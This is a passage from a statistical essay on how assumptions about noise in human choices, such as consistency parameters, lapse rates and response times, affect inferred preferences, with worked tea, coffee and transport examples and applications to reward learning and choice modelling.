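Let F(A, t) be the share of her A choices that she makes within time t, and define F(B, t) in the same way. If

p(A) × F(A, t) ≥ p(B) × F(B, t) for every time t

then she prefers A to B on average, or is indifferent. The proof rests on an identity for the average of v:

average of v = ∫₀^∞ [P(v > k) − P(v < −k)] dk

The condition makes the bracket zero or positive for every k, so the average cannot be negative. Because the noise averages zero, the average of v is u(A) − u(B). The proof does not require symmetric noise or any particular formula linking time to strength of preference.

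For the tea drinker, the condition means that if the analyst sorts her 100 choices from fastest to slowest and counts down the list, coffee choices must never outnumber tea choices. Her coffee choices can still be somewhat quicker than her tea choices. If she made 5 of her 20 coffee choices within one second, the condition requires that she made at least 5 of her 80 tea choices in that time.

The diner who prefers fish but orders pasta 60% of the time shows how this guards against error. When she orders fish, she wants it a great deal and orders quickly, so fish leads among her fastest orders. Pasta overtakes it only once the slower orders are counted. The condition therefore fails for both dishes, and the analyst draws no conclusion instead of wrongly inferring that she prefers pasta. The method can't reveal that she prefers fish, though, because a dish must still lead at the end of the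 count to meet the condition, and the dish in the lead then is always the one she ordered more often.

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that the condition settles slightly more than 60% of the choices in a data set collected by Clithero, counting only pairs on which people did not always choose the same way. The remaining choices are not necessarily cases of lopsided noise. If noise is symmetric and the assumption about time holds, the true choice and time distributions always meet the condition, but a small sample can violate it by chance.

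The condition also depends on preference strength affecting speed in the same way for both options. If the tea tin is in front, the tea drinker may reach for it faster even though she doesn't like tea any more than before. Pooling data across people causes another problem, since some people are faster at everything. Benkert and colleagues handle this by dividing each person's time by the time she takes on a simple baseline question, such as one about her age or occupation. They also give conditions under which tests still work when other random influences affect the times.

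Response times do not fix the scale of β. If someone doubled every value and all the noise, and response times depended on v/2 instead of v, the choices and times would be the same. But response times can help when noise differs from pair to pair. For example, if β can differ by pair, we can no longer rank salad against pasta from the choices of the man who picks soup over salad 80% of the time and soup over pasta 60% of the time.

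If the noise is symmetric, v is above its average on half of all occasions. For a pair in which the man picks soup with probability p, these occasions produce the fastest 1/(2p) of his soup choices, which is 62.5% of them against salad and 83.3% against pasta. The slowest time in each group is his time when v equals its average. If that time is three seconds for salad and two seconds for pasta, he prefers soup to pasta more strongly than he prefers soup to salad. He therefore prefers salad to pasta, the opposite of what a single β would imply. This inference holds only if the link between time and strength is the same for both pairs. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used the method on two sets of repeated choices between gambles, where it predicted held-out choices better than standard models did.

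Response times can also help with defaults. Suppose 70% of the workers in an office take tea when the tea tin is in front, and 50% take tea when the coffee is in front. Workers who prefer tea should take it faster in the first arrangement than an indifferent worker would, and workers who prefer coffee should do the same with coffee in the second. These two groups make up the whole office, so the analyst looks for the time by which the share who have chosen tea in the first arrangement and the share who have chosen coffee in the second add up to 100%. If the tea share is 60% and the coffee share is 40% at that point, then 60% of workers prefer tea. Benkert and colleagues assume that both arrangements push an indifferent person equally hard and that she chooses equally fast in each. They checked their version of the method on an experiment that also included a neutral arrangement, and they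 describe the method's prediction as strikingly accurate.

Other researchers have used response times to test whether puzzling choices are just noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) studied people whose choices go in a circle, such as tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. In two data sets, they concluded that a substantial proportion of these circles reflected real preferences and that no model combining a consistent ranking with noise could explain them. *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues) reached a similar conclusion about the common ratio effect, in which people switch from a safer gamble to a riskier one when both gambles' chances of winning fall by the same proportion. Expected utility theory rules out this switch. In both cases, a model that attributed the pattern to noise would have been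 wrong about what people prefer. For surveys, *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) proposes a method that uses response times to infer group preferences and also estimates response bias.

Reward learning usually has only one answer per comparison, which is too little for the theorem. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts comparisons into groups, for example by labeller, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest answer. The reward model then learns to predict a larger preference difference the faster a comparison was answered relative to others within its group. Because the method uses only the order of times within a group, it can allow for one labeller being slower than another. It still assumes that faster answers within a group indicate stronger preferences, which could be false if some of a labeller's comparisons involve much longer texts.

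On artificial data, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full data set while using only 61% to 83% of the data. When the experimenters shuffled the response times, the improvement disappeared, so it came from the times. But these times were simulated from models in which stronger preferences produce faster choices. In the experiments with text, the method ranked comparisons by how much labellers agreed, not by response time. These results show that the method can exploit a good signal of preference strength, but not whether the response times of people who read chatbot answers provide one.

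### Several people judging the same options

An analyst can also estimate people's preferences and their consistency together. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) does this for labellers who all judge from the same underlying values. The method works because those shared values make the preference difference between any two answers the same for every labeller. Ana's log-odds of picking the better answer are her β times that difference, and Ben's are his β times the same difference, so dividing one by the other gives the ratio of their β values. If Ana picks the better answer 80% of the time and Ben picks it 67% of the time, their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.69, so Ana is twice as consistent. The analyst can recover only this ratio, because the overall scale of the preference differences is still unknown.

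The assumption of shared values is hard to test with one pair, because some ratio will always fit as long as both people lean the same way. If Ana picks the better answer in a second pair 95% of the time, Ben's log-odds should again be half of hers, so he should pick it 81% of the time. If he also picks it 95% of the time, the model is wrong about at least one of them. Larger data sets allow many such tests. Ten people who judge the same 20 pairs produce 200 choice probabilities, which the model must fit with 20 preference differences and nine ratios.

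The model can be badly wrong about someone with unusual tastes. Suppose Carla always prefers the shorter answer and everyone else usually prefers the longer one. If β can't be negative, the value that fits her best is zero. The model then treats her consistent choices as random, and her votes don't affect the estimated preferences. Asking Carla the same questions again would reveal the mistake, because she would give the same answers.

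### Noisy people and people who disagree

Carla's second set of answers helps only if the analyst knows which votes are hers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous single votes on a question reveal only the overall share of votes for each option. If votes split evenly, everyone may be choosing at random, half the people may firmly prefer A and the other half B, or nobody may be able to rank the options and the form forces them to pick one. All three groups produce the same votes, so collecting more votes of this kind would not distinguish them.

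Even when one option has a clear lead, the range of possible explanations stays wide. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the average is 0.6 when A gets 80% of the votes. Saravanan and colleagues show that up to 40% of people could then have no preference and be answering at random. Lasting disagreement, which they measure as the variance between people's average answers, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.64. Its upper limit falls as the share of people without a preference rises.

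Asking some of the same people again narrows this down. If V is the lasting disagreement, then

V / 2 = (rate at which two different people disagree) − (rate at which one person disagrees with herself)

The labellers mentioned earlier agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, so two different labellers disagree 27% of the time. How much of that disagreement is noise depends on how often a labeller reverses her own answer when she sees the same comparison again. If she reverses it 27% of the time, all the disagreement comes from noise. If she never does, it all comes from lasting differences between labellers. If she reverses it 10% of the time, lasting differences account for 17 of the 27 percentage points. Saravanan and colleagues suggest keeping anonymous votes for most of the data and collecting repeat answers on a smaller subset.

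The formula assumes that a person's two answers are related only because the same person gave them. Memory can violate this assumption too. If all the disagreement comes from noise but labellers copy half of their second answers from memory, they reverse themselves only 13.5% of the time, and the formula wrongly treats half the disagreement as lasting.

Lasting disagreement can also appear when everyone prefers the same answer. Suppose half the labellers are careful and pick that answer 95% of the time, while the other half are careless and pick it 65% of the time. Two different labellers disagree 32% of the time, and one labeller disagrees with herself 27.5% of the time on average. The formula finds some lasting disagreement because the careless labellers stay careless. To tell carelessness from a difference in preferences, the analyst needs to follow the same people across several questions.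 A careless labeller will split her choices almost evenly on many of them, while a dissenter like Carla will consistently oppose the majority on some.

An option to abstain can show how many people have no preference, which repeats can't. Saravanan and colleagues tested anonymous votes with and without repeats and abstentions, using artificial data built to match their theory. They asked whether an analyst could tell when to treat disagreement as noise, when to personalise and when to ask again. Votes alone did little better than chance. The analyst could identify lasting disagreement from repeats and a lack of preference from abstentions, but needed the full combination to identify all three cases reliably. The theory assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either option when forced to pick. If they tend to click the first option instead, even the overall vote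 share is biased.

### The range each method gives

Only some of these methods put numbers on β, and the units differ.

| Method | Range it yields | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | Log-odds for each pair and an upper limit on the lapse rate, such as 0.02 if people reverse obvious choices 2% of the time | Answers are independent and preferences stay fixed | Memory hides noise, and changes of mind look like noise |
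| Calibration tasks | β in the units of the task, such as 0.45 to 2.70 across 25 people judging bars | Noise is similar in the task and in real choices | A person is careful in one and careless in the other |
| Ratings against two bars | The average and noise of each option, in units of the distance between the bars | Ratings and comparisons share the same normally distributed noise | The bars move, or raters differ |
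| Response times | No range for β, but a test of which majorities reflect preferences, which settled slightly more than 60% of choices in Clithero's data | Stronger preferences produce faster choices, equally for both options | Something other than preference affects speed |
| Joint estimation | Ratios of β between people | Everyone shares the same values | People with unusual tastes look random |
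| Repeats by some of the same people | The share of disagreement that lasts, from none to all | A person's repeated answers are independent | Memory or lasting carelessness looks like a difference in taste |

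## Re-estimating preferences across a range of noise levels

Measuring the noise usually leaves a range of plausible values. An analyst can estimate the preferences at several values in that range and look for the break-even noise level, at which a decision based on the estimates would change. If every plausible value lies on the same side of the break-even level, uncertainty about the noise does not affect that decision.

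### The procedure

The analyst first writes down the conclusion and the decision that depends on it. "She likes tea" is too vague to test, so the conclusion needs a threshold that an estimate can cross, as in "She prefers tea to coffee by enough to justify a more expensive kettle." Conclusions that depend only on signs, rankings or ratios need no further work, since changing one β for all choices cannot alter them.

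The next step is to choose a noise family, the kind of error the model allows. Varying β suits errors of judgment, and varying the lapse rate suits careless answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes a lapse rate of 0.1, on the grounds that human raters have a constant chance of making a mistake, however large the difference in reward. The raters compared video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds over an average question, so some careless answers seem likely.

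Definitions of the lapse rate vary. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that tests reward learning on simulated human teachers, gives its teachers a β and also reverses a fraction ε of their answers. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so reversing 5% of answers has the same effect as a lapse rate of 10%. *The psychometric function I*, by Wichmann and Hill, studies how accuracy in perception tasks depends on stimulus strength. It uses λ for the drop in accuracy on the easiest questions, which is also half the lapse rate as defined here. An analyst who borrows a figure from another study should check which definition that study uses.

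Mistakes on easy questions may not be lapses. A person with poor sensitivity may get even the easiest questions in an experiment wrong, so *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they would remain however easy the questions became.

Errors may also depend on who is answering. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, compared survey answers about receiving food stamps with official records. If errors are unrelated to people's characteristics, they shrink every effect on the probability of a "yes" by the same proportion. With a lapse rate of 0.1, a change that raises the chance of choosing A by 10 percentage points appears to raise it by 9. But when errors were related to people's characteristics, corrections that assumed they were unrelated made the bias worse in every case Meyer and Mittag examined. An analyst who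 suspects such errors should include a noise family that allows them.

The range of noise levels should come from measurements where possible, and the analyst should fix it before seeing any results. Because β multiplies preference differences, it makes sense to space its values by a constant factor, as in 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Lapse rates need finer steps. In simulations, Wichmann and Hill found that fixing the lapse rate in advance gave nearly unbiased estimates only when the true rate was within about two percentage points of the fixed one. The rates they fitted for a single observer ran from 0 to 10%. (Both figures use the definition of the lapse rate given here.)

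They therefore recommend estimating the lapse rate together with the other parameters, within narrow limits. Prins, in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, tried to replicate their results and still found substantial bias, especially when a computer chose each question based on earlier answers. Prins suggests estimating one lapse rate from all of an observer's data, which is more reliable than estimating one for each condition. An analyst can report this estimate alongside the results for fixed lapse rates.

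At each noise level, the analyst refits the whole model and records the sign of each preference difference, the ranking, the ratios, the sizes and the resulting decision. If the decision differs between two neighbouring noise levels, the break-even level lies between them, and the analyst can find it by trying values in between.

### Example: lapses

The tea drinker picks loose-leaf tea over tea bags 80% of the time and fresh milk over long-life milk 60% of the time. A friend who buys her groceries wants to know which upgrade gives her more for the money. Upgrading the tea costs four times as much as upgrading the milk, so it is the better buy only if her preference for loose-leaf tea is more than four times as strong as her preference for fresh milk.

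If a share λ of her choices are random, her preference difference is

u(A) − u(B) = ln((p − λ/2) / (1 − p − λ/2)) / β

where p is the share of choices that go to A. With β at 1, the estimates are:

| Lapse rate λ | Loose-leaf over bags | Fresh over long-life milk | Ratio | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 3.4 | Fresh milk |
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.45 | 3.6 | Fresh milk |
| 0.2 | 1.95 | 0.51 | 3.8 | Fresh milk |
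| 0.3 | 2.57 | 0.59 | 4.4 | Loose-leaf tea |

Both differences grow with the lapse rate, but the larger one grows faster, because random choices are a larger share of the 20% of choices that went to tea bags than of the 40% that went to long-life milk. The break-even lapse rate is about 0.25, so if the friend is confident that she chooses at random less often than that, he should buy the milk. Changing β would not affect this decision.

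The choices also limit how high the lapse rate can go. At a rate of 0.4, random choices would account for all the tea bags she picked, and the estimated preference for loose-leaf tea would be infinite. At any higher rate, even an infinite preference would produce less than an 80% share on average. A small sample rules out these higher rates less firmly. With a lapse rate of 0.5, she could pick loose-leaf tea at most 75% of the time on average, but she would still have about a 15% chance of picking it at least 80 times in 100 choices. In 1,000 choices, the chance of a share of 80% or more would be below 0.1%.

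The friend therefore has two boundaries, one where his conclusion fails and one where the assumption no longer fits the choices. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) draws similar boundaries for a method of estimating cause and effect. In that method, the data rule out the strictest assumptions and the conclusion fails under the loosest, leaving a range in between where the conclusion holds. The data set the same boundary for every conclusion, but the break-even point depends on the conclusion. For example, the claim that the ratio is below 3.5 already fails at a lapse rate of about 0.06.

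Lapses distort estimates most on questions that people nearly always answer correctly. Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who answers 299 questions at six levels of difficulty, with no mistakes at the easiest level. She then blinks during the last question, an easy one, and guesses wrong. In a model without lapses, this one answer cuts the slope of her accuracy curve, which plays the role of β, from 1.045 to 0.560. If the model also estimates the lapse rate, the slope is 1.062.

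### Example: careful and careless judges

The assumed noise can change a ranking when an analyst pools sources that differ in consistency. Suppose careful judges choose A over B 73% of the time, careless judges choose C over B 62% of the time, and nobody compares A with C. Both groups share the same values but each has its own β.

| β of careful judges | β of careless judges | A over B | C over B | Ranking |
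|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.49 | A above C |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | Almost tied |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | C above A |

The log-odds are 0.99 for A over B and 0.49 for C over B. A ranks first as long as the careful judges' β is less than about twice the careless judges' β. The ranking depends only on the ratio, so β values of 4 and 1 give the same ranking as 2 and 0.5. A ratio above 2 is easily possible, since the most consistent person in the angled-bar experiment had six times the β of the least consistent. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices with one β would put A first.

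### Varying two assumptions together

The careless judges may also lapse. If 30% of their answers are random, their other answers favour C over B more strongly than 62% suggests, so C can overtake A at a smaller ratio of β values. Assuming that the careful judges never lapse, the break-even ratio falls as follows:

| Lapse rate of careless judges | Break-even ratio of β values |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
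| 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 |

Testing noise assumptions one at a time can make a ranking seem more secure than it is. Suppose the analyst first tries a β ratio of 1.5 with no lapses, then a lapse rate of 0.3 with equal β values. A ranks first in both tests, but C ranks first when the β ratio is 1.5 and the lapse rate is 0.3.

The pairs of values in the table trace what Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, call a breakdown frontier. Masten and Poirier start with a conclusion and look for the weakest combinations of assumptions that still support it, whereas analysts usually start with assumptions and see what conclusions follow. They call all the combinations that support the conclusion the robust region, and the frontier is its edge. Stronger claims have smaller robust regions. Using data on former child soldiers in northern Uganda,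 they found that sufficiently weak claims about the effect on wages held when two assumptions failed together. Some stronger claims held up fairly well if one assumption failed but not necessarily if the other did.

The frontier also shows how the analyst can relax one assumption by tightening another. For instance, if she can show that the careless judges lapse less than 10% of the time, A ranks first even if the careful judges are up to 1.8 times as consistent.

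### Example: a prior

A prior is the probability assigned to each possible preference before any choices are observed. Suppose an analyst knows that the preference difference between A and B is either +1 or −1 and considers both equally likely. The person then chooses A three times and B once. Under the logistic rule, each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by e^β and each choice of B divides them by e^β, so the final odds are e^(2β) to 1.

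The outcome depends on β even though only the direction of preference is uncertain. The last column of the table shows the outcome when the analyst assigns +1 a prior probability of only 25%.

| β | Confidence in +1, starting from 50% | Confidence in +1, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 48% |
| 1 | 88% | 71% |
| 2 | 98% | 95% |

If the analyst initially thinks a preference is 50% likely and will act only when she is at least 95% sure of it, she needs a β of at least about 1.47. If she starts at 25%, the choices make that preference more likely than not only if β is above 0.55, so which preference seems more likely depends on the assumed noise level. Setting β too high makes her overconfident, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful in reward learning.

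The prior fixes the size of the difference at 1, so rescaling the values can no longer compensate for a change in β. With enough data, the analyst could infer β from the choices, because the observed log-odds of choosing A would approach either β or −β. Four choices are far too few for that, since they are only 1.5 times as likely at a β of 0.5 as at a β of 2. If the person instead chose A 30 times in 40, the odds in favour of +1 would be about 22,000 to 1 even at a β of 0.5, and the analyst would hardly need to know the noise level to infer the sign of the difference.

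### How the shifts compare with sampling error

Whether a shift matters also depends on how uncertain the original estimate was. If the tea drinker picks loose-leaf tea 80 times in 100, the log-odds are 1.39 with a standard error of 0.25, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.90 to 1.88. Raising the lapse rate from 0 to 0.1 increases the estimate by 0.22, less than one standard error, while raising β from 1 to 2 lowers the estimated preference difference by 0.69, nearly three standard errors.

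More data reduce the sampling error but not these shifts. With 10,000 choices, the standard error would be 0.025, and the same change in the lapse rate would move the estimate by nine standard errors. In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, adding trials narrowed the confidence intervals but left the bias from fixing the lapse rate at zero about the same size, so the intervals often missed the true value in the largest samples.

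Ratios can be much less certain than the differences they are calculated from. With 100 choices per pair, the ratio of 3.4 between the tea drinker's two preferences has a standard error of roughly 1.8. Raising the lapse rate to 0.3 changes the ratio by only 1.0, so her friend should collect more choices before worrying about lapses. With 10,000 choices per pair, the standard error would be about 0.18, and the lapse rate would be the larger problem.

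The assumed noise level also changes the standard error. At a lapse rate of 0.3, the estimate for loose-leaf tea is 2.57 and its standard error is 0.86, more than three times as large as before. So few tea-bag choices remain after subtracting the random ones that a handful more or fewer would change the estimate a lot.

The break-even level also has sampling error, because the analyst computes it from the same choices. Masten and Poirier use one-sided confidence limits for their frontiers because they want to find how far the assumptions can safely be relaxed. For the two groups of judges, the lower 95% limit on the break-even ratio is about 1.0 with 100 comparisons per pair and 1.6 with 1,000. With the smaller sample, the analyst can barely conclude that A ranks above C even if both groups are equally consistent.

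### Common mistakes

A common shortcut is to fit the model once and divide the estimates by different values of β. This works for a single β if nothing else in the model sets a scale, but many models include a prior or a penalty on large values, which does set one. Suppose a person chooses A over B 8 times in 10 and the model has a standard normal prior, which pulls the estimated difference towards zero. At β = 1, the most probable difference is 0.90. At β = 2, the shortcut gives 0.45 and refitting gives 0.60. At β = 0.5, the shortcut gives 1.79 and refitting gives only 0.93, because the prior cancels nearly all of the expected increase.

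Reward models often contain such penalties. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights and adjusted the penalty's strength by comparing the model's performance on training data and held-out data. Anyone varying the noise level in a similar model should repeat that adjustment at each value. Christiano and colleagues also rescaled the predicted rewards to have a constant standard deviation. This hides a simple change of scale but not the change in ratios caused by a different lapse rate. The shortcut also fails for the two groups of judges, because the analyst has to give each group its own β while fitting the model.

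Varying one assumption at a time is another common mistake. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) observes that most people outside the specialist field think sensitivity analysis means only this. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, a 2017 review, found that 8 of 18 papers in economics and finance varied one assumption at a time, while 5 used a global analysis, which varies them together. Of 33 computer science papers, 9 used the one-at-a-time method and 21 used the global one.

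*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) objects that changing one factor at a time ignores interactions and explores only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Three assumptions with five values each give 125 combinations, and changing one assumption at a time from a baseline covers only 13 of them. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, likewise warn that local methods are informative only about the point where the analyst applies them. Trying only the two ends of a range can also mislead, because the estimate may not change evenly between them. Raising the lapse rate from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.22 to the estimate for loose-leaf tea, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.62.

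An analyst who chooses the range after seeing the results can make almost any conclusion look robust. She could truthfully report that A ranks above C at every β ratio from 1 to 1.9 without mentioning that the ranking reverses just above 2. Writing down the range and its source beforehand prevents this. If she later finds a good reason to widen or narrow the range, she can report the results for both ranges.

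Tuning a noise setting is useful but does not replace a sensitivity analysis. In their work on biased comparisons, Horter and colleagues compute β from the estimated chance that a choice reflects a bias. One setting determines how high that chance must be before β falls substantially, and another determines how sharply it falls. They choose the pair that best separates correct from biased answers in a validation set. These settings suit those data, but a user with different data would also want to know how much the results change when the settings are wrong. Horter and colleagues do vary how biased the training labels are, from one to five biased labels for each correct one.

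Analysts also tend to treat a measured noise level as exact. Suppose a calibration task puts the tea drinker's β at 1 with a standard error of 0.3. Combining this uncertainty with the sampling error in her 100 choices raises the standard error of her preference difference from 0.25 to about 0.49. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, show how uncertainty about noise can alter a conclusion. They simulated two data sets, each with a consistent group and a noisier group that had the same preferences. In both data sets, the noisier group's scale was about a fifth of the consistent group's. All four of the noisier group's preferences were statistically significant in the data set that gave the more precise estimate of that scale, but none were in the other.

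Finally, a different estimate is not necessarily better. Meyer and Mittag note that when a correction changes the results, the original model probably has a problem, but the correction may also have problems.

### Reporting the results

Davis and colleagues recommend reporting each group's scale factor and rescaled preferences. They reviewed 15 papers that used models with different noise levels for different groups. None discussed how rescaling the preferences for another group might change its conclusions, and some did not report the scale factors.

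The report should also distinguish the size of an estimate from the robustness of the conclusion. *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) makes this distinction for estimates of how efficiently firms produce. A small preference difference that holds at every plausible noise level is more robust than a large one that depends on a narrow set of assumptions about noise.

The table below is an example report for the two groups of judges, with 1,000 comparisons per pair. It assumes that the noise ranges came from a calibration task and repeated questions.

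| What to report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion and decision | A ranks above C, so the analyst recommends A |
| Noise family | Logistic rule with a separate β for each group, plus lapses among the careless judges |
| Range and source, fixed before fitting | Careful judges 1.5 to 3 times as consistent, from a calibration task; lapse rate of 0 to 0.2, from repeated obvious questions |
| Assumptions not varied | Both groups share the same values, the noise is symmetric and there are no defaults |
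| Baseline result | With equal β values and no lapses, A is 0.99 above B and C is 0.49 above B |
| Results across the range, with the careless judges' β set to 1 | From A ahead of C by 0.17 to C ahead of A by 0.29 |
| Break-even level | A β ratio of 2.0 with no lapses, or 1.6 with a lapse rate of 0.2 |
| Sampling error | Lower 95% limit of 1.6 on the break-even ratio with no lapses |
| Result for the decision | Unsettled, because the break-even ratio lies inside the plausible range |

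In this case, the analyst could try to measure the β ratio more precisely, but it would be easier to ask some of the judges to compare A with C directly. The majority choice would then determine the ranking at any plausible noise level.

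## Comparing people, groups and ways of asking

A difference in noise between two groups can look like a difference in preferences. A change in β multiplies all the coefficients by the same factor, so an analyst can check whether the groups' coefficients all differ by the same factor. Suppose each minute saved on a bus journey adds 0.04 to the log-odds that townspeople take the bus, but only 0.02 for villagers. If the fare coefficient is also half as large for villagers, noise alone could explain the difference. If the fare coefficient is the same in both groups, the groups must trade off time and money differently.

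### Testing whether two groups differ only in noise

Choice modellers have turned this comparison into a statistical test, which they usually credit to a 1993 paper by Swait and Louviere. It uses the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to all the observed choices. Davis and colleagues work through four steps:

1. Fit a separate logit model to each group and add the two log-likelihoods.
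2. Fit one model to both groups, with the same coefficients and the same noise level, and check whether it fits significantly worse.
3. Fit one model with the same coefficients and a scale factor that multiplies all of one group's coefficients, and repeat the check.
4. Write out the coefficients at each group's own scale and see whether their interpretation changes.

For the check, analysts double the loss in log-likelihood and compare it with a chi-squared threshold. If the model fails in step 2 but passes in step 3, they usually conclude that the groups have the same preferences but different amounts of noise. With K coefficients, the separate models have 2K free parameters and the model in step 3 has K + 1, so the test in step 3 has K − 1 degrees of freedom. With a single coefficient it has none, and any two groups whose coefficients have the same sign will pass.

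Passing this test can be misleading. Davis and colleagues studied 318 people who chose between projects to compensate for damage to marine wildlife, and deliberately split off 68 who seemed to have chosen at random. Separate models for the two groups had a combined log-likelihood of −1,734.5. Requiring the groups to have the same preferences and scale factor lowered it to −1,839.0, which gives a test statistic of 209 against a threshold of about 11. Letting only the scale factor differ gave −1,738.7 and a statistic of 8.3 against a threshold of 9.5, so the two groups passed as having the same preferences. But the scale factor for the 68 people was about 0.00000002. Any preferences multiplied by a number that small look like random choice, so we can't tell from the result what these people wanted.

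The same mistake can be much harder to spot when the scale factor is less extreme. Davis and colleagues simulated two groups of 5,000 people who chose between options with four attributes. The first group cared about all four, while the second, noisier group cared about only two. The groups passed the test almost perfectly (p = 0.9995) with a scale factor of 0.32. For one of the attributes that the second group ignored, the first group's coefficient was 0.12, so the shared model gave the second group a coefficient of 0.04. The second group's standard error was roughly 0.06, too large to distinguish 0.04 from the true value, zero. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about nine times as many choices. An analyst should therefore check how large a difference the test could have detected before treating a pass as evidence of shared preferences.

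The test can also compare two ways of asking the same people. In a survey, 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations saw four reasons at a time for not monitoring marine management areas and picked the most and least important. The two kinds of answers passed the test for sharing the same preferences, with a scale factor of 0.37 for the "least important" choices. When Davis and colleagues also let noise differ between respondents, three quarters of the sample showed no clear preference except an aversion to one reason, which appeared only in their "most important" choices. Most of the apparent ranking of reasons came from the other quarter, about 13 people.

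### Noise that differs from person to person

In these comparisons, the analyst usually knows in advance which choices belong to which group. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues instead let noise vary between individuals without specifying whose choices were noisier (*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, 2007). They compared three models on ten sets of survey choices about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. In the first, a mixed logit, the weights people give each attribute vary according to a normal distribution. In the second, everyone has the same weights and only the noise level varies. The third allows both kinds of variation.

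Fiebig and colleagues judged the models by three criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. On two of them, a model with person-specific noise did best in all ten data sets (the combined model in seven and the noise-only model in three). On the third, which has the lightest penalty, the mixed logit did very slightly better in the two data sets on charge cards. The models with person-specific noise did better because they could accommodate both people who decided almost entirely on one attribute and people who chose nearly at random. Variation in noise accounted for more of the improvement in fit for choices about medicine and mobile phones than for choices about pizza, holidays or charge cards. Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that people differ more in consistency when the options are complex.

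Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that a better fit is not evidence of differences in noise. Since choices determine only the product of β and a person's weights, someone who chooses very consistently looks the same as someone who feels strongly about everything. A mixed logit can represent both cases if it allows the weights to be correlated, so that people who respond strongly to time also tend to respond strongly to cost. Multiplying normally distributed weights by a random noise factor does make their distribution lopsided with longer tails, and the better fit may come from that change in shape.

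Hess and Rose demonstrate this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between two routes that differed in time and cost. A normal distribution was a poor choice for the weights, since the estimates without person-specific noise imply that about 37% of travellers prefer longer journeys. Yet adding person-specific noise to the model with correlated, normally distributed weights raised the log-likelihood by 307 for one extra parameter, which would have been strong evidence that people differed in noise by the standards of earlier studies.

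They then switched to the lognormal distribution, which gives everyone a preference for shorter and cheaper journeys. Two lognormal variables multiplied together give another lognormal variable, so adding noise no longer changes the shape. The fits were:

| How travellers differ | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated weights, same noise | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| Uncorrelated weights, person-specific noise | 5 | −9,326.5 |
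| Correlated weights, same noise | 5 | −9,326.7 |
| Correlated weights, person-specific noise | 6 | −9,323.9 |

The second and third models fit equally well, although one implies large differences in noise and the other none. When the weights are allowed to correlate, adding person-specific noise improves the fit by less than 3, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error.

How the analyst explains differences between travellers can change practical conclusions. A simple logit that treated everyone alike gave a value of travel time of 38 kroner an hour. When Hess and Rose kept the weights the same for everyone but let the noise vary between people, the value fell to 9 kroner. Changing a single β for everyone does not affect willingness to pay, but the model with varying noise attributes every difference between travellers to noise, including differences in how they trade time against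 money. It also fits far worse than the four models in the table.

Fiebig and colleagues agree with Hess and Rose that choices cannot distinguish variation in noise from variation in the overall size of people's weights. Their models may still predict choices well, but the estimated spread of noise does not measure how much people differ in carelessness. Hess and Rose do not object to models that link noise to something measured, such as the question's difficulty or a separate indicator of the respondent's engagement. Even then, the measured variable might also be related to preferences.

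### Random answers and attitudes to risk

Noise can also create a false link between a preference and a personal trait. Several experiments found that people who scored lower on cognitive tests were more risk averse, meaning more willing to give up some average payoff for safety. In the 2013 working paper *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues suggest that the design of the questions may produce this link.

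Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of adults aged 18 to 80 to take part online for real money. About 11% responded. The first experiment had 2,334 participants, and 1,396 of them completed a second one a year later. The researchers measured cognitive ability with 20 visual puzzles.

Each experiment presented a list of ten choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one, each with two equally likely outcomes. In the first list, the safer gamble paid 30 or 50 kroner, and the riskier one paid either 5 kroner or a prize that rose from 60 to 220 down the list. In the second, the safer gamble paid 25 or 45 kroner, and the prize in the riskier one rose from 40 to 215. Someone who cares only about average payoffs would switch to the riskier gamble at the third choice in the first list and the sixth in the second. Andersson and colleagues used the number of safe choices as their measure of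 risk aversion.

Random answers pull this number towards five. If a person's preferences call for k safe choices out of ten and her lapse rate is λ, the expected number is

k(1 − λ/2) + (10 − k)λ/2 = k + λ(5 − k)

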